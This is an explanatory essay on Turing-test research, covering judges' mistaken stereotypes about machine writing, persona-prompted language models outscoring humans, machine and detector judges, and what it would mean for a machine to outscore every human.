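Judges paid even less attention to intelligence when they explained their verdicts. In the 2024 experiment, 43% of the reasons concerned style, such as spelling, grammar and tone, and another 24% concerned social and emotional qualities like humour. Only 10% were about knowledge or reasoning, according to Jones and Bergen. In the three-party games, judges most often mentioned style (27%) and the way the conversation went (23%), for instance that a witness kept avoiding questions. Many could only say that they had a feeling. (These categories are loose. When two people labelled the same games in 2024, only about half of one person's labels for reasons matched the other's.)

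Judges also interpreted the same clues in opposite ways. In the public test, Jones and Bergen found that judges called witnesses machines for being too formal or too informal, for writing too much or too little, and for grammar that was too good or unconvincingly bad.

Two judges in the 2024 experiment drew opposite conclusions from slow replies. One was completely certain that GPT-4 was human because it had taken a while to look up Addis Ababa, but the delay was artificial. The other was completely certain that a real person was an AI because the replies took a long time and the witness wouldn't say exactly where they had grown up.

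Judges made these mistakes even when they were confident. With ELIZA, more confident judges were more often right. The link was weaker for the GPT models and reversed for human witnesses, with more confident judges more often wrong. If judges had been guessing at random, their confidence would have been unrelated to their accuracy. The pattern looks more like people applying a rule they trust to witnesses who don't fit it.

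The reasons judges gave in the public test suggest what the rule was. When they correctly decided that a person was human, they often mentioned a plausible life story. When they wrongly decided that a machine was human, they often mentioned its slang and abbreviations, which they rarely mentioned for real people. So informality persuaded judges mainly when it came from a machine. The developers had made the machines informal because judges associate informality with people, but the real people were less informal, or at least less so in ways that judges found worth mentioning.

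Witnesses caused some of the errors. A few people in the public test pretended to be AIs for fun, and judges who believed them were deceived by a human rather than misled by a stereotype. Other judges recognised the pretence as a very human thing to do. The researchers kept both kinds of game in the data, so the 66% rate at which people were judged human may underestimate how often they succeed when they try to seem human.

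### What judges expect of a machine

Jones and Bergen conclude that the Turing test measures how well a witness fits the judge's idea of a human, and how badly it fits the judge's idea of an AI, rather than how human the witness is. A machine can therefore outscore people by fitting the first idea better than they do and the second idea worse.

Judges seem to expect an AI to be polite, formal, knowledgeable and a little bland. The evidence comes mostly from the witnesses they didn't suspect. Some judges in the three-party games chose ELIZA over a real person because it was "sarcastic", or because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. ELIZA has no sense of humour and can't lose its temper, but the judges mistook its evasions for a person's bad manners. Some players of the public test thought ELIZA was "too bad" to be a current AI.

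Judges' expectations of AI help explain how ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, could do as well as GPT-4o did when it had no persona. GPT-4o wrote like the chatty, helpful assistant that judges had in mind, but ELIZA didn't, because it predates that stereotype by decades. ELIZA also makes few factual mistakes because it rarely states facts.

The same expectations count against people who know a lot or write carefully. In 1991, for example, some judges took a Shakespeare enthusiast for a program. Learned people have an even harder time seeming human today, because judges know that a machine can answer almost anything. According to UC San Diego, Bergen said of the test that "the real issue isn't raw brainpower" now that AI can answer many questions faster and more accurately than people.

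However, the stereotype is partly true. Most AI assistants are more knowledgeable and more polite than the average person, and in the three-party games, judges were among the most accurate when they said they had picked a witness as the human because it didn't know something. The stereotype misleads judges when a developer knows what they expect and designs the machine to do the opposite.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of people admit to not knowing something during a five-minute chat, but only 5% of ordinary AI assistants do. Such an admission should multiply the judge's odds that the witness is human by 40 ÷ 5 = 8. If a persona prompt then makes the machine admit ignorance in 60% of its chats, the same admission should multiply the odds by 40 ÷ 60, or two thirds, which makes it slight evidence of a machine. A judge who hasn't noticed the change will still multiply by 8, wrongly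 treating the admission as strong evidence of a human.

Jones and Bergen's prompts did much the same thing in practice. The one from 2024 told the model that it didn't know much and was happy to admit it. It also warned the model not to overdo the slang, which was sensible. When judges in that experiment thought a GPT model or a person was an AI, their most common reasons were that the witness seemed to be forcing a persona, was too informal or had no personality. Some judges had evidently begun to see informality as a sign of a machine imitating a person. That makes people who use a lot of slang more likely to be mistaken for machines, as formal writers already are because of the older stereotype that machines write formally.

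If judges' expectations keep changing, a score is only valid for a while. The same model, playing the same persona, could win most of its games one year and lose most of them the next, without becoming any less capable, because judges had learnt to recognise the character. Similarly, a person often mistaken for a machine could be judged human more often once machines stopped writing in that person's style.

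### Faces, profiles and poems

Outside the Turing test, people have also rated artificial things as more human than real ones. The best-known studies are from 2022 to 2024 and used systems that are now several generations old.

In *AI Hyperrealism* (2023), Elizabeth Miller and colleagues showed people photographs of white faces, half real and half made by an image generator. Participants judged about 66% of the artificial faces to be human, compared with 51% of the real ones. That gives a sensitivity (d′) of about −0.4, so people noticed a difference but interpreted it the wrong way round. They took well-proportioned and familiar-looking faces for real, but such faces were more common among the artificial ones. Those who made the most mistakes tended to be the most confident. The effect didn't extend to faces of other races, probably because the generator was trained mostly on photographs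 of white people and was worse at producing other faces.

Maurice Jakesch, Jeffrey Hancock and Mor Naaman reported similar mistakes in judging writing in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (2023). In six experiments, 4,600 people read short self-descriptions of the kind found on dating, job and holiday-rental sites, and did barely better than chance at telling which ones an AI had written. They tended to judge a description human if it said "I", used contractions or mentioned family, but none of these reliably indicated a human author. When the researchers chose AI-written descriptions with more of the features readers associated with human authors, readers judged them human more often than descriptions written by people. This is the closest parallel to a persona prompt, because the researchers deliberately exploited readers' expectations.

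For a study published in 2024, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery asked more than 1,600 people to tell poems by well-known poets from ChatGPT's imitations. The participants answered correctly about 47% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, and called the imitations human more often than the originals. Porter and Machery suspect that the readers, who were not experts, found the imitations easier to follow and mistook the difficulty of the real poems for a machine's incoherence.

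The later work by Zhao and colleagues supports the general point that people rely on outdated or mistaken clues. But their judges still did better than chance against GPT-5, so artificial writing doesn't automatically seem more human than human writing. Judges in a Turing test should also have an advantage over readers of a poem or a profile because they can ask questions, though they lose much of that advantage by making small talk.

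Artificial items might also score well in studies like these because they vary less, even if they don't seem more human on average. Suppose people and machines leave equally human impressions on average, but the machines' impressions are half as spread out. If judges put their cut-off 0.44 of a human standard deviation below the average, as in the 2024 experiment, they will judge 67% of people and 81% of machines to be human. The machines score higher because they don't leave the very strange impressions that some real people, faces and poems do.

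This can't account for GPT-4.5's results, though. In a three-party test, the judge compares two witnesses directly. If the two bell curves have the same centre, each witness will win half the time, however narrow one curve is. GPT-4.5 with the persona won 73% of its games, so it must typically have seemed more human to judges than its opponents did.

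## Would better judges or longer conversations change the result?

Critics of short Turing tests usually ask for longer conversations or better judges, and experimenters have tried several versions of each. Extra time has helped judges a little at most. Knowing a lot about machine writing helps more, though mainly when the machine isn't playing a character. Detection software does best, but a test with software as the judge no longer measures whether a machine can fool people.

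### More time

Machines passed in Jones and Bergen's fifteen-minute games and in the Finnish test, where games lasted up to 100 minutes. GPT-4 Turbo failed in the New Zealand experiment, which included Turing's man-woman game and had no time limit. *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2025) reports that all but one of the participants correctly identified the machine.

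The lack of a time limit may have had little to do with this result. GPT-4 Turbo was older than any language model that has passed a three-party test. According to Jones and Bergen, judges in earlier three-party tests picked out older models more than 90% of the time. To isolate the effect of time, an experimenter would have to use one model with one prompt and randomly assign judges to short or long games.

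Jones and Bergen could make a rougher comparison of shorter and longer conversations within their five-minute games, because judges were free to stop early. Judges were more accurate in longer games against LLaMa but less accurate in longer ones against ELIZA, and for all the machines together the link between length and accuracy was too weak to distinguish from chance. The ELIZA result probably comes from judges choosing when to stop, rather than from extra time making them less accurate. A judge who recognises a crude chatbot at once has no reason to go on, so the long ELIZA games would mostly be the ones in which the judge was confused. The LLaMa result gives more reason to think that extra time helps judges, but it is one of several comparisons, and one of them could easily look significant by luck.

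If each message gives the judge the same amount of independent evidence, the judge's sensitivity (d′) should grow with the square root of the number of messages, because the evidence grows in proportion to that number and the random noise grows only with its square root. Three times as many messages would multiply sensitivity by √3, or about 1.7. A judge who picked the human in 64% of short three-party games would then do so in about 73% of the longer ones.

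Extra evidence makes a judge who misreads it less accurate. In the five-minute games against GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt, judges were right 27% of the time, a d′ of −0.87. Three times as much of the same evidence, misread in the same way, would lower d′ to −1.5 and the share of correct verdicts to 14%. More time helps only if judges already have the right idea of how machines write, or use the time to discover that they are mistaken.

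Some judges may have done the latter in the fifteen-minute games. The accuracy of Prolific judges against LLaMa rose closer to chance in those games, though the change could be luck.

Other experiments also show small gains from longer conversations. *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, by Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, reports 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges. In most tests, the judges looked at a finished piece of work and said whether a human or a machine had produced it, but some tests used conversations of up to 24 messages. Judges identified both humans and machines slightly more accurately the further a conversation had gone. The pattern was much the same in conversations of up to 48 messages.

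In a smaller live experiment by the same group, 28 people judged 188 games against a version of Meta's Llama 3 whose safeguards the researchers had removed. Detection improved with more exchanges, up to a maximum of eight. Judges start a live game with almost no evidence, so it makes sense that the first few exchanges would help more than the thirtieth.

### People who know machine writing well

The best evidence that some people can reliably recognise machine text comes from finished articles. In 2025, Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer published *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text*. They hired people to read 300 non-fiction articles and decide whether a person or a language model had written each one. The majority vote of five readers who often used chatbots for writing was wrong about one article, even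 though the researchers had paraphrased some of the machine articles or had a model rewrite them to sound more human.

A majority vote is more accurate than the individual voters if they do better than chance. If each of five readers is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right 99% of the time. For judges who do worse than chance, voting lowers accuracy. With five judges who are each right 27% of the time, as in the games against GPT-4.5, the majority would be right only 13% of the time. So the jury Turing suggested in 1952 wouldn't have helped those judges unless some jurors had judged correctly and persuaded the rest.

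There are several reasons why people who can spot a machine's article might still fail to spot a machine in conversation:

- **Length.** Jones and Bergen limited each message to 300 characters. In a typical five-minute game, a witness sent about four messages to the judge, which comes to some 200 words at most. An article usually has several times as many.
- **Style.** A model that writes an article mostly uses its ordinary formal style, which frequent users know well. A persona prompt tells the model to avoid that style and write in slang and fragments.
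- **Comparison with human work.** Professional writers revise their articles, and an experienced reader knows roughly what to expect from them. People in a chat type whatever occurs to them, and their messages vary much more in quality.

A live judge can at least ask questions, but small talk wastes most of that advantage.

Zhang and colleagues tested expertise more directly by giving their language tasks to 33 AI experts, who recognised machine responses more often than other judges did. The experts were about as good as everyone else at recognising human responses, so they seem to have been better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. With only 33 experts, though, the study could have missed a modest rise in how often they mistook human responses for machine ones.

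Practice has helped less. Zhang and colleagues trained some judges by telling them after each verdict whether it was right, then tested them without feedback. The trained judges did slightly better, but the improvement was small enough to be due to chance. The training was also short, and someone who has used a chatbot for writing every week for a year has seen far more machine text than an experimenter can show in one session.

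People who are more familiar with AI tend to be better at detecting it in spoken conversations. In *Human or Machine?*, 397 people played an online game in which they listened to recorded conversations, most between 20 and 60 seconds long, and decided whether one of the speakers was a machine. They earned points for correct answers, and a public leaderboard ranked them. Those who said they were most familiar with AI were right 78.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for the least familiar. Younger players also did better than older ones and may have used AI more, so the figures don't show how much of the advantage came from familiarity itself.

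Among Jones and Bergen's judges, by contrast, familiarity with chatbots made no consistent difference. The persona prompt may be the main reason, because it removes most of the habits that frequent users learn to recognise. The speech systems' habits were harder to hide. Some systems were told to play a friend or a parent and to sound more human, but they still spoke with a mechanically regular rhythm and rarely hesitated, said "um" or took an audible breath. Judges called the nine systems human in 7% to 31% of verdicts, but called real people human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese.

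If this explanation is right, an expert on persona-prompted models would do better than an expert on chatbots in general. Jones and Bergen wonder whether people could become such experts by practicing with feedback, or could learn the most effective tactics, such as jailbreaks. Testing either idea would be cheap.

### Judges who know the witness

Another way to give judges an advantage is to have the machine imitate someone they know. In Wellyanto and colleagues' Personal Imitation Game, a judge chats for up to ten minutes with two hidden players, a friend and an impostor who claims to be that friend.

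The researchers first ran the game with ten groups of three people who knew each other well. All three discussed a made-up emergency, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper. Judges picked the real friend in 17 of 30 rounds (57%, with a 95% interval from 39% to 73%). Friendship didn't reliably help, presumably because the impostor was a friend too. All three judges guessed wrong in the closest group of friends, while all three guessed right in each of the next two closest groups.

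In the machine version, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro impersonated one of the researchers. He gave it a 2,400-word autobiography, the results of a personality test and a description of his writing style. Before each reply, the software also searched about 434,000 messages from ten years of his private conversations, of which he had written about two fifths, and added the 50 most relevant passages to the prompt. It then waited and typed at human speed, so a reply took about 25 seconds.

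The 20 judges were friends of the human player and had known him for six years on average. They picked him over the machine in 13 of 20 rounds, too few to show that they did better than the judges in the games between people.

The judges' explanations are more informative than their scores. The machine had learnt the author's style but exaggerated it. One judge noticed too many emojis, and another noticed the same greeting three times in the same format. One friend complained that the machine didn't push back, as the author would have, when he called it incompetent. Another recognised the real author because he mentioned New Orleans, where they had been to a bachelor party. The machine had that message too, but didn't follow up on it.

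The judges might have done better if the rules had let them use everything they knew. Wellyanto and colleagues wanted a real conversation, so they gave each round a topic and warned players that they would lose the prize if they asked unrelated personal questions, such as what the judge had given the target for his last birthday. A friend who can ask that has an enormous advantage over a stranger, and over most impostors. The judges also didn't know that one of the players might be a machine. They were looking for a friend's imitation of the author, and when asked afterwards, only 6 of the 20 said they had suspected an AI.

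The experiment had no strangers as judges, so we can't tell from it whether acquaintances judge better than strangers. On that question, Wellyanto and colleagues cite the Individual Turing Test, a separate project in which people ranked possible replies by how likely they were to have come from a particular person. The machine's replies did far better with strangers than with people who knew the person. In another project, IMPersona, judges who knew the person took the best version of the machine for human 44% of the time. The developers had to train the model further on that person's messages to reach that rate.

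Acquaintances are probably harder to fool, but mainly because the machine's task is harder. It has to seem like one particular person, and it can fail at that while still seeming human. Most of the judges who rejected the author's imitator thought it was a different person. Passing this test would be more impressive than passing the ordinary one, but a machine that fails it might still pass the ordinary one.

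### Reading instead of asking

Judges who ask poor questions may do little better than judges who ask none. Researchers can test this by separating questioning from judging. In a displaced Turing test, people read the transcript of a finished game and give their own verdict, while in an inverted test a machine reads and judges it. Stuart Watt proposed the inverted test in 1996 as a way to find out whether a machine has a human-like understanding of other minds.

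Jones, Bergen and Ishika Rathi first compared live judges with readers in 2024 and found the live judges about 16 percentage points more accurate, but the two groups came from different populations. For a second experiment, reported in *Judging the Judges*, they recruited both groups from the same pool of students at about the same time. The live judges played 616 two-party games, mostly against GPT-4o with various prompts, and 50 other students then read 50 transcripts each. The readers were right 60% of the time and the live judges 64%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

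Asking the questions may give judges a small advantage that the experiment couldn't detect, but it clearly didn't give these judges a large one. Judges who rarely follow up on a weak answer lose little when someone else asks the questions. The readers also mistook the best persona for a human slightly more often than the live judges did, 84% of the time compared with 77%. They called real people human only 73% of the time. They received no feedback on their 50 transcripts and did not improve as they worked through them.

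When Rathi and colleagues asked GPT-4o to judge the same transcripts, it was right only 49% of the time and did worse on longer ones. They conclude that GPT-4o is less sensitive than people to the difference between people and machines, but their figures suggest otherwise. The last two columns below show sensitivity and lean, calculated from the rates they report.

| Judge | People called human | Machines called human | Sensitivity (d′) | Lean (c) |
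| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Live human judge | 71% | 40% | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Human reader | 73% | 47% | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 75% | 0.7 | −1.0 |

By this calculation, GPT-4o was about as sensitive as the human readers. It scored badly because it answered "human" for 81% of the transcripts, although almost two thirds of the games had a machine witness. The calculation assumes bell curves of equal width, and it is less reliable for a judge that favours one answer so strongly. Still, it suggests that GPT-4o would have done better in a three-party test, where a judge can't call both witnesses human.

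Watt wanted a machine judge to attribute minds to the same things that people do, even by mistake, so he wouldn't have scored GPT-4o by accuracy. GPT-4o also did badly by his standard. Rathi and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 if two judges agree no more often than chance and 1 if they always agree. Human readers scored 0.54 with each other and 0.43 with the live judges. GPT-4o scored between 0.20 and 0.27 with people.

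### Newer machine judges

Machine judges have improved a great deal since then. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) turned 557 of the five-minute games from Jones and Bergen's three-party test into a benchmark, a fixed set of problems for comparing AI systems. In each problem, the system reads the judge's conversations with the human witness and the machine from the same game, and must say which is which.

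The table shows how often the original human judges and two recent language models were right. The published percentages imply that the machine had a persona prompt in 271 of the games.

| Judge | Machine without a persona | Machine with a persona | All games |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human judges in the live games | 69% | 40% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96% | 59% | 78% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 58% | 76% |

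The machines had almost no chance against these judges without a persona, but came close to passing with one. If Claude Opus 4.6 had been the judge, the persona-prompted machines would have won 41% of their games, which is significantly below 50% for a sample of this size. They won 60% with human judges. The games and the machines' replies are identical in both cases, so the difference between a clear pass and a narrow failure comes only from the judge.

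The most accurate judge was GPTZero, a commercial program that detects machine text. It was right in 89% of the games when it saw only the witnesses' messages. Programs of this type calculate how predictable each word is, given the words before it, and language models tend to choose more predictable words than people do. The persona prompts hardly affected GPTZero's accuracy. A model prompted to use slang and leave out capital letters still chooses rather predictable slang.

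GPTZero was right about ELIZA only 59% of the time, while human judges caught it in about three quarters of its games, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 recognised it as a machine every time. GPTZero did worse because ELIZA's replies come from rules that a person wrote and don't have the statistical pattern of a language model's text. Hager and colleagues conclude that GPTZero detects language models and not AI in general.

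Longer transcripts weren't consistently easier for any of these judges, although there were too few very long ones to draw firm conclusions. The judge model's size and release date mattered more. GPT-4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small recent model, did no better than guessing. GPT-3.5 was right only 40% of the time, so it apparently misread the evidence much as people do.

These scores may overstate how well the newest models would judge machines of their own generation. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 came out later than the machines whose transcripts they judged, and may have been trained on a lot of text by those machines. Their training data could also have included the games, since Jones and Bergen's transcripts are public. A fairer test would have a new judge assess an equally new witness. But the models also had to rely on the questions human judges had asked, and might do better if they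 could ask their own.

### Why machine judges succeed in one study and fail in another

GPT-4o did badly at judging transcripts, while GPTZero did well. *Human or Machine?* reports that nine ready-made AI models couldn't reliably tell human speech from machine speech. The main difference between the successful and unsuccessful judges is whether they had learnt from examples of the kind they had to classify.

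Zhang and colleagues used labelled examples to train very simple judges called support vector machines, programs that look for the boundary that best separates two groups. In the image captioning task, the program correctly identified 72% of human captions and 83% of machine ones, compared with 67% and 46% for human judges. In the conversation task, the program was given only one sentence at a time and correctly identified 65% of human sentences and 67% of machine ones, compared with 66% and 47% for people who read the entire conversation.

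Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Can You Spot the Bot?*, a summary of the research, highlights word association, a task in which people and machines respond to a word with another word. The trained judge caught 91% of the machine responses, while people caught 47%. The trained judge also did better than people overall, so its higher catch rate didn't come only from being more inclined to answer "machine".

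Much of the programs' advantage came from practice. When Zhang and colleagues gave the programs only as many training examples as human judges had received with feedback, people did better at captions, the programs did better at word association, and they were about equal at conversation. The programs also did less well against a machine whose work they hadn't seen. In the conversation task, they then did slightly worse than people, although people had the advantage of reading more than one sentence.

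ChatGPT judged conversations poorly when given no examples, but a single labelled conversation in its prompt was enough to make it roughly as good as human judges. It then recognised 59% of human participants and 56% of machine ones.

In speech, ready-made models used as judges had to listen for rhythm, stress and breath, which aren't in a transcript, and the speech systems' words were close to human standards of coherence and memory. The researchers therefore trained their own judge, which rates each conversation on 18 features of human-likeness, such as intonation and emotional expression, then combines the ratings into a verdict. It performed well, and its ratings show developers which features gave a machine away.

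In one case, untrained people did better than any of these programs. Besides their tests with finished conversations, Zhang and colleagues built a mobile app in which a judge questioned a person and GPT-3.5 at the same time. Judges identified the machine in every game, even when the researchers asked the human to act like a machine. But GPT-3.5, like ELIZA, was easy to identify. It sometimes refused to answer and explained that it was an AI, and its replies differed from people's in length and timing. After the researchers switched to Llama 3 without safeguards, judges no longer identified the machine every time.

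### Whose mistakes the test measures

Some of these remedies would make human judges more accurate. The most promising is experience with how current machines write, and longer games probably help judges who know what to look for. Other remedies replace the original judges and measure the replacements' mistakes instead. Transcript readers are other people with less control over the questions, and GPTZero is a program whose mistakes have little in common with people's.

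Which mistakes matter depends on why someone runs the test. An experimenter who wants to know whether a chatbot could deceive people online should use ordinary judges, and perhaps not even tell them that a machine may be present. Wellyanto and colleagues point out that people usually believe others are who they claim to be, so a machine that fools a suspicious judge will deceive people more easily outside the test. If the question is whether a machine's conversation differs from a human's at all, the experimenter should use the best detector available. For that purpose, Jones and Bergen's win rates greatly overstate the machine's success.

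A detector is a poor substitute for Turing's judge, however. Turing excluded the sound of a person's voice from the test, and a faint statistical pattern in their choice of words seems just as irrelevant to whether they can think. Developers could also train a model to avoid the pattern. Hager and colleagues analysed the judges' errors in more detail but withheld the results because they feared people would use a list of clues to tune systems to the benchmark.

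A detector can also rank machines in an order that no human judge would accept. With GPTZero as the judge, ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, would rank as the most human machine in the experiment. It would win 41% of its games, while the language models together would win about 10% or less.

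## What would it mean to outperform every human on the test?

The proposed milestone is the day a machine scores higher on the Turing test than any human would. The idea has no settled name and no well-known original statement. It also does not specify the judge. Different judges would rank the same machines and people in different orders, so any claim that a machine has outscored every human applies only to a particular kind of judge.

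*My AI milestone*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes an "anti-turing test", which humanity fails once people in general aren't sure whether the people they talk to are bots. That could happen without any machine outscoring a human. If judges called 60% of people and 50% of machines human, nobody could be sure about a stranger online, but people would still be ahead.

### Three readings of "every human"

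A machine could beat the average person, beat each person head to head, or score higher than the best human score.

To beat the average person, a machine must win more than 50% of its games against a mixed group of people. GPT-4.5 with a persona prompt won 73% of its games in Jones and Bergen's five-minute test, so if the milestone requires only this, it happened in 2025. But millions of people could still beat a machine that beats the average person, so this is a strange way to understand "every human".

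To beat each person head to head, the machine would have to play many three-party games against that person and win more than half of them. The margin could be tiny, so a machine would qualify if it won 51% of its games against the most convincing person alive and more against everyone else.

To beat the best human score, the machine has to score higher than the top person when everyone faces the same kind of judge and the same kind of opponent. This usually gives the same result as head-to-head games, but not always. Suppose a machine wins 90% of its games against average opponents, and a woman called Ann wins 85% of hers. Despite her lower score, Ann might still beat the machine whenever they meet, perhaps because her bluntness with the judge makes the machine's good manners look artificial.

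In two-party tests, which have no head-to-head games, the best human score may be impossible to beat. At the third Loebner contest, three of the five people apparently convinced every judge that they were human. A machine could have tied with those three but not beaten them, because they had scored 100%. With few verdicts per person, the top score also depends heavily on luck. If 100 people each have a 67% chance of being judged human in any one verdict, and each receives ten verdicts, there is an 84% chance that at least one gets a perfect score.

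The phrase "than any human *would*" also covers people who have never taken the test, presumably doing their best. The Loebner contest gave its Most Human Human award to the most convincing of a handful of volunteers, most of whom had done little to prepare. Someone with coaching and a large cash prize at stake might do much better, though nobody knows how much.

### How good would the best person be?

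Log-odds give a rough idea of how far a machine that beats the average person would still have to go. The log-odds of a win rate *p* are ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), so 50% becomes 0, 73% becomes about 1.0, 88% about 2 and 95% about 3. Suppose every witness, human or machine, has a single number for how convincing they are, with the average person at 0. If A's number is *a* and B's is *b*, then

A's win rate against B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*))

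Chess ratings work in much the same way, and a difference of 1.0 on this scale equals about 174 points on the usual Elo scale. When applied to two people, the formula describes an imaginary game in which the judge decides which one seems more human.

A 73% win rate puts GPT-4.5 about 1.0 above the average person. The share of people who are higher still depends on how much people vary. If their numbers form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, GPT-4.5 is two standard deviations above the average, and about 2% of people would beat it more often than not. If the standard deviation is 1.0, GPT-4.5 is only one standard deviation above the average, and about 16% of people would.

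If ability follows a bell curve, the best of eight billion people is about 6.3 standard deviations above the average. With a standard deviation of 0.5, that person is about 3.2 above the average and wins 96% of games against average opponents. A machine would need the same win rate just to match them.

| Assumed spread (standard deviation) | People who would beat a machine at 1.0 | That share of eight billion | Win rate against the average person that equals the best human |
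| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0.003% | 250,000 | 83% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 180 million | 96% |
| 1.0 | 16% | 1.3 billion | 99.8% |

What it would mean to outperform every human depends almost entirely on how much people vary in how often judges call them human, and nobody has measured that. The Loebner contests suggest that the variation isn't tiny. In 1993, six of eight judges called one person human and only three of eight said the same of another, a gap of about 1.6 in log-odds. But eight verdicts each is very little data, and the two people had different topics to talk about.

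The calculation also treats the 73%, an average over many opponents, as a win rate against one average person. Averaging over people of very different ability pulls a win rate towards 50%. Correcting for that with a spread of 1.0 raises the machine's estimated ability from 1.0 to about 1.2 and lowers the share of people who would beat it from 16% to about 12%. The model can't represent the example with Ann, because one number per witness can't describe someone who does worse against average opponents but wins the direct match.

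The figures for the best human are less certain than the rest. A bell curve that fits ordinary people well may be badly wrong about the most convincing person on Earth, because 6.3 standard deviations is far beyond anything a typical sample would include. A win rate of 99.8% may not even be possible. If judges click the wrong button once in every hundred games, no witness, human or machine, can win more than 99%. With a spread of 1.0, these errors would hide any difference between a machine and the best few people.

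Still, the example shows how far apart the three readings can be. With a spread of 0.5, a machine could win 90% of its games against average people and still be far below the best human. It would be at 2.2, or 4.4 standard deviations above the average, and about 45,000 people would beat it.

### How many games it would take to show this

A small lead takes many games to demonstrate. If a machine's true win rate against one person is 55%, an experimenter would need about 600 games to have an 80% chance of showing that the machine is ahead (using a one-sided test at the usual 5% level). At five minutes each, that is about fifty hours of conversation. If the true win rate is 73%, about 27 games are enough. Most of the testing would therefore be against people who are nearly as good as the machine, and they are the opponents who matter for this milestone.

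Someone who plays 600 games will also learn what judges respond to, especially if they hear the results, and may become much more convincing. The experimenter could treat this improvement as interference with the measurement or as the person showing their full ability. If the milestone is about what any human *would* score, the second view seems better.

Nor can anyone test every human. Suppose an experimenter picks 300 people at random and establishes beyond doubt that the machine beats all of them. With 95% confidence, the share of people who could beat it is then below about 1%, or 80 million people. If the machine beat 3,000 people instead, that limit would fall to eight million. Random sampling is a very poor way to learn about the single best person, so any claim about all eight billion has to rest on assumptions about how ability at the test is distributed.

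It makes more sense to look for the strongest opponents directly. An organiser could recruit actors, confidence tricksters and former winners of the Most Human Human award, coach them, pay them for each win and have the machine play each of them 600 times. With twenty opponents, that would take 12,000 games, which is a lot for a university experiment but not for a popular website like *Human or Not?*, which attracted about 1.5 million players. If the machine won all twenty matches, the organiser could claim that it had beaten the best people they could find. That claim would be worth making, and others could challenge it by putting forward a twenty-first opponent.

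### Why a very high score is an odd kind of success

Shieber (2004) compares the Turing test to measuring length. To find out whether something is a metre long, we put it next to an object we already accept as a metre long and see whether we can tell the two lengths apart. The Turing test likewise compares a machine with something we already accept as intelligent.

On this view, the best possible result in a three-party test is 50%. A rod can match the standard metre, but it can't be more exactly a metre long than the standard is. If it is longer or shorter, it isn't a metre long. Similarly, a machine that wins 96% of its games differs from people in some way that judges notice, but they take the difference as a sign of humanity.

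Two machines at opposite ends of the ranking may be about equally easy to tell from people. GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games and ELIZA won 23%, which puts them 23 and 27 points away from 50%. By that measure, ELIZA was only slightly easier to tell from its opponents than GPT-4.5 was, although judges usually labelled GPT-4.5 the human and ELIZA the machine.

Every percentage point a machine scores above 50% also depends on judges continuing to hold mistaken ideas about people or machines. A judge who knew exactly how people and this machine write in these games, and made the best use of the conversation, would be right at least half the time, because even tossing a coin would do that well. Against such a judge, the machine's true win rate could not exceed 50%. It could reach 50% only by writing exactly as people do, since any difference would help the judge.

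This would make the milestone fragile. Suppose a machine reaches 96%, and newspapers report this and advise judges to pick whichever witness seems *less* human. If judges follow the advice and their impressions stay the same, the machine's win rate falls to 4%. In practice judges would adapt more slowly and the developer would change the prompt, but the machine could keep a very high score only while it stayed ahead of the judges. No advice to judges could lower the win rate of a machine that imitated people perfectly.

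A machine can fit judges' ideas of a human better than any actual person does, so a score higher than every human's would still mean something. But it would measure how closely the machine matches what judges expect, which actual people are not necessarily especially good at.

### Could a machine simply be the best at persuading judges?

One reply is that convincing judges is a skill, and there is nothing odd about being the best at it. Turing's man-woman game supports this. A man who misled the judge 80% of the time would be an excellent player, and it would be unreasonable to mark him down for seeming more like a woman than the woman did. A machine that took his place and misled judges more often would be a better player.

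The metre comparison suits a test of whether a machine's conversation differs from a person's, where the best score is 50%. If the test is instead meant to find the better impostor, the persuasion view applies, and a higher score is always better, up to 100%. The proposed milestone has to refer to this second version, since nothing can be more indistinguishable from a human than a human is.

But then the machine should compete against human impostors. In most experiments its opponents are honest witnesses who are only being themselves, so beating them is weak evidence that the machine is a better impostor than a human. Wellyanto and colleagues made the right kind of comparison in ten rounds against human impostors, but the impostors were friends of the researcher with no special talent for acting.

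The result also depends on who is judging. Jones and Bergen's persona-prompted machines beat people when humans judged, but would have lost most of the same games with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge. Chess has rules that determine who wins, whereas a machine that beats everyone at the Turing test has only shown that it could persuade a particular panel at a particular time, and a new panel might prefer someone else. An organiser could reduce this problem by using many kinds of judge, including people who know machine writing well, and requiring the machine to win with all of them. The coin-tossing argument implies that any machine would be less likely to succeed with better-informed judges.

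Even if a machine were indisputably the best at the test, that would show little beyond its skill at persuasion. Suppose bank clerks accept a forger's signatures more readily than the customers' own, because real customers scrawl and the forger doesn't. His success shows that he is very good at forging signatures and reveals a lot about what clerks look for, but it doesn't make him better than the customers at being themselves. Similarly, the reply does establish that a player can be the best at the imitation game, but being the best wouldn't make a machine more human than people, or show that it was better than them at anything the judges hadn't tested.

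### The video game bots that outscored people

Machines have already outscored the average person in a contest to seem human. In the BotPrize, an international competition that started in 2008, programs called bots played the first-person shooter Unreal Tournament 2004 against each other and about the same number of people. Besides their normal weapons, all players carried a "judging gun" for tagging opponents as human or bot. A bot's humanness rating was the percentage of its tags that said "human", and it needed a rating above 50% to win the grand prize.

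No bot managed this until 2012, the centenary of Turing's birth, when two did. Schrum, Karpov and Miikkulainen built one, UT², and the Romanian computer scientist Mihai Polceanu built the other, MirrorBot. The UT² team's paper, *BotPrize 2012 Champion*, lists the scores of all six bots. UT Austin's *Artificially Intelligent Game Bots Pass the Turing Test on Turing's Centenary* (2012) gives the average for the human players.

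| Player | Humanness rating |
| --- | --- |
| MirrorBot | 52.2% |
| UT² | 51.9% |
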